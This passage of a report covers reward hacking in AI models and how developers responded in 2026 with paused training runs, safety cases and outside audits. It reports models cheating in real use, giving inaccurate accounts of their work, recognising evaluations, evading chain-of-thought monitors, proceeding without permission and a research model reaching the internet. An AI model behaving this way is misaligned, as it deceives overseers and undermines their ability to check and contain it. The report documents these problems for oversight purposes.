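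A researcher commenting on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* thinks people often disagree about fixing reward hacking because some mean reducing it and others mean eliminating it. The commenter thinks that safety training may have led o3 to avoid reward hacking mostly for the right reasons, but that some of the improvement came from o3 recognising evaluations, and that it still cheated in real use. The evidence that reward hacking can be reduced is fairly good, but none of these studies shows that it can be eliminated.

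### What developers say is missing

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that it held back its largest planned training run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* adds that OpenAI was improving its rewards for safe behaviour. Anthropic paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning too, according to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*.

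In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. Testing revealed these faults before release, but only after OpenAI had trained the whole model. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning.

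In guidelines published that month, OpenAI aims to gather evidence before and during training. Its ideal is a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI applies the idea to training runs, and calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

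Besides repairing graders, the guidelines call for reviewing training data, studying earlier runs, stress-testing the model and tracking whether it recognises tests. Senior leaders must approve a run, and staff who disagree should record their objections. Thezvi thinks the full list would be a great improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The practices should remove many faults, but they don't limit how far the remaining graders can overrate bad behaviour. A guarantee like the one for small environments would need such a limit.

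By then OpenAI had also halted training of its most capable models because a research model had briefly reached the internet. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company resumed training on 1 October with more safeguards and barred internet access during frontier training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI states that it has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also admits that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, and so depends heavily on containing its models.

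The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work, according to an OpenAI report quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi. The model also showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Its 0.8% in Gray Swan's scenarios may therefore understate how often it cheats when it doesn't recognise a test.

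In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on the study of reward-seeking, will spend four months testing several claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will have access to training data, saved versions of models and records of changes made during training. Apollo plans to publish its findings on training incentives, including the questions it couldn't assess, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence.
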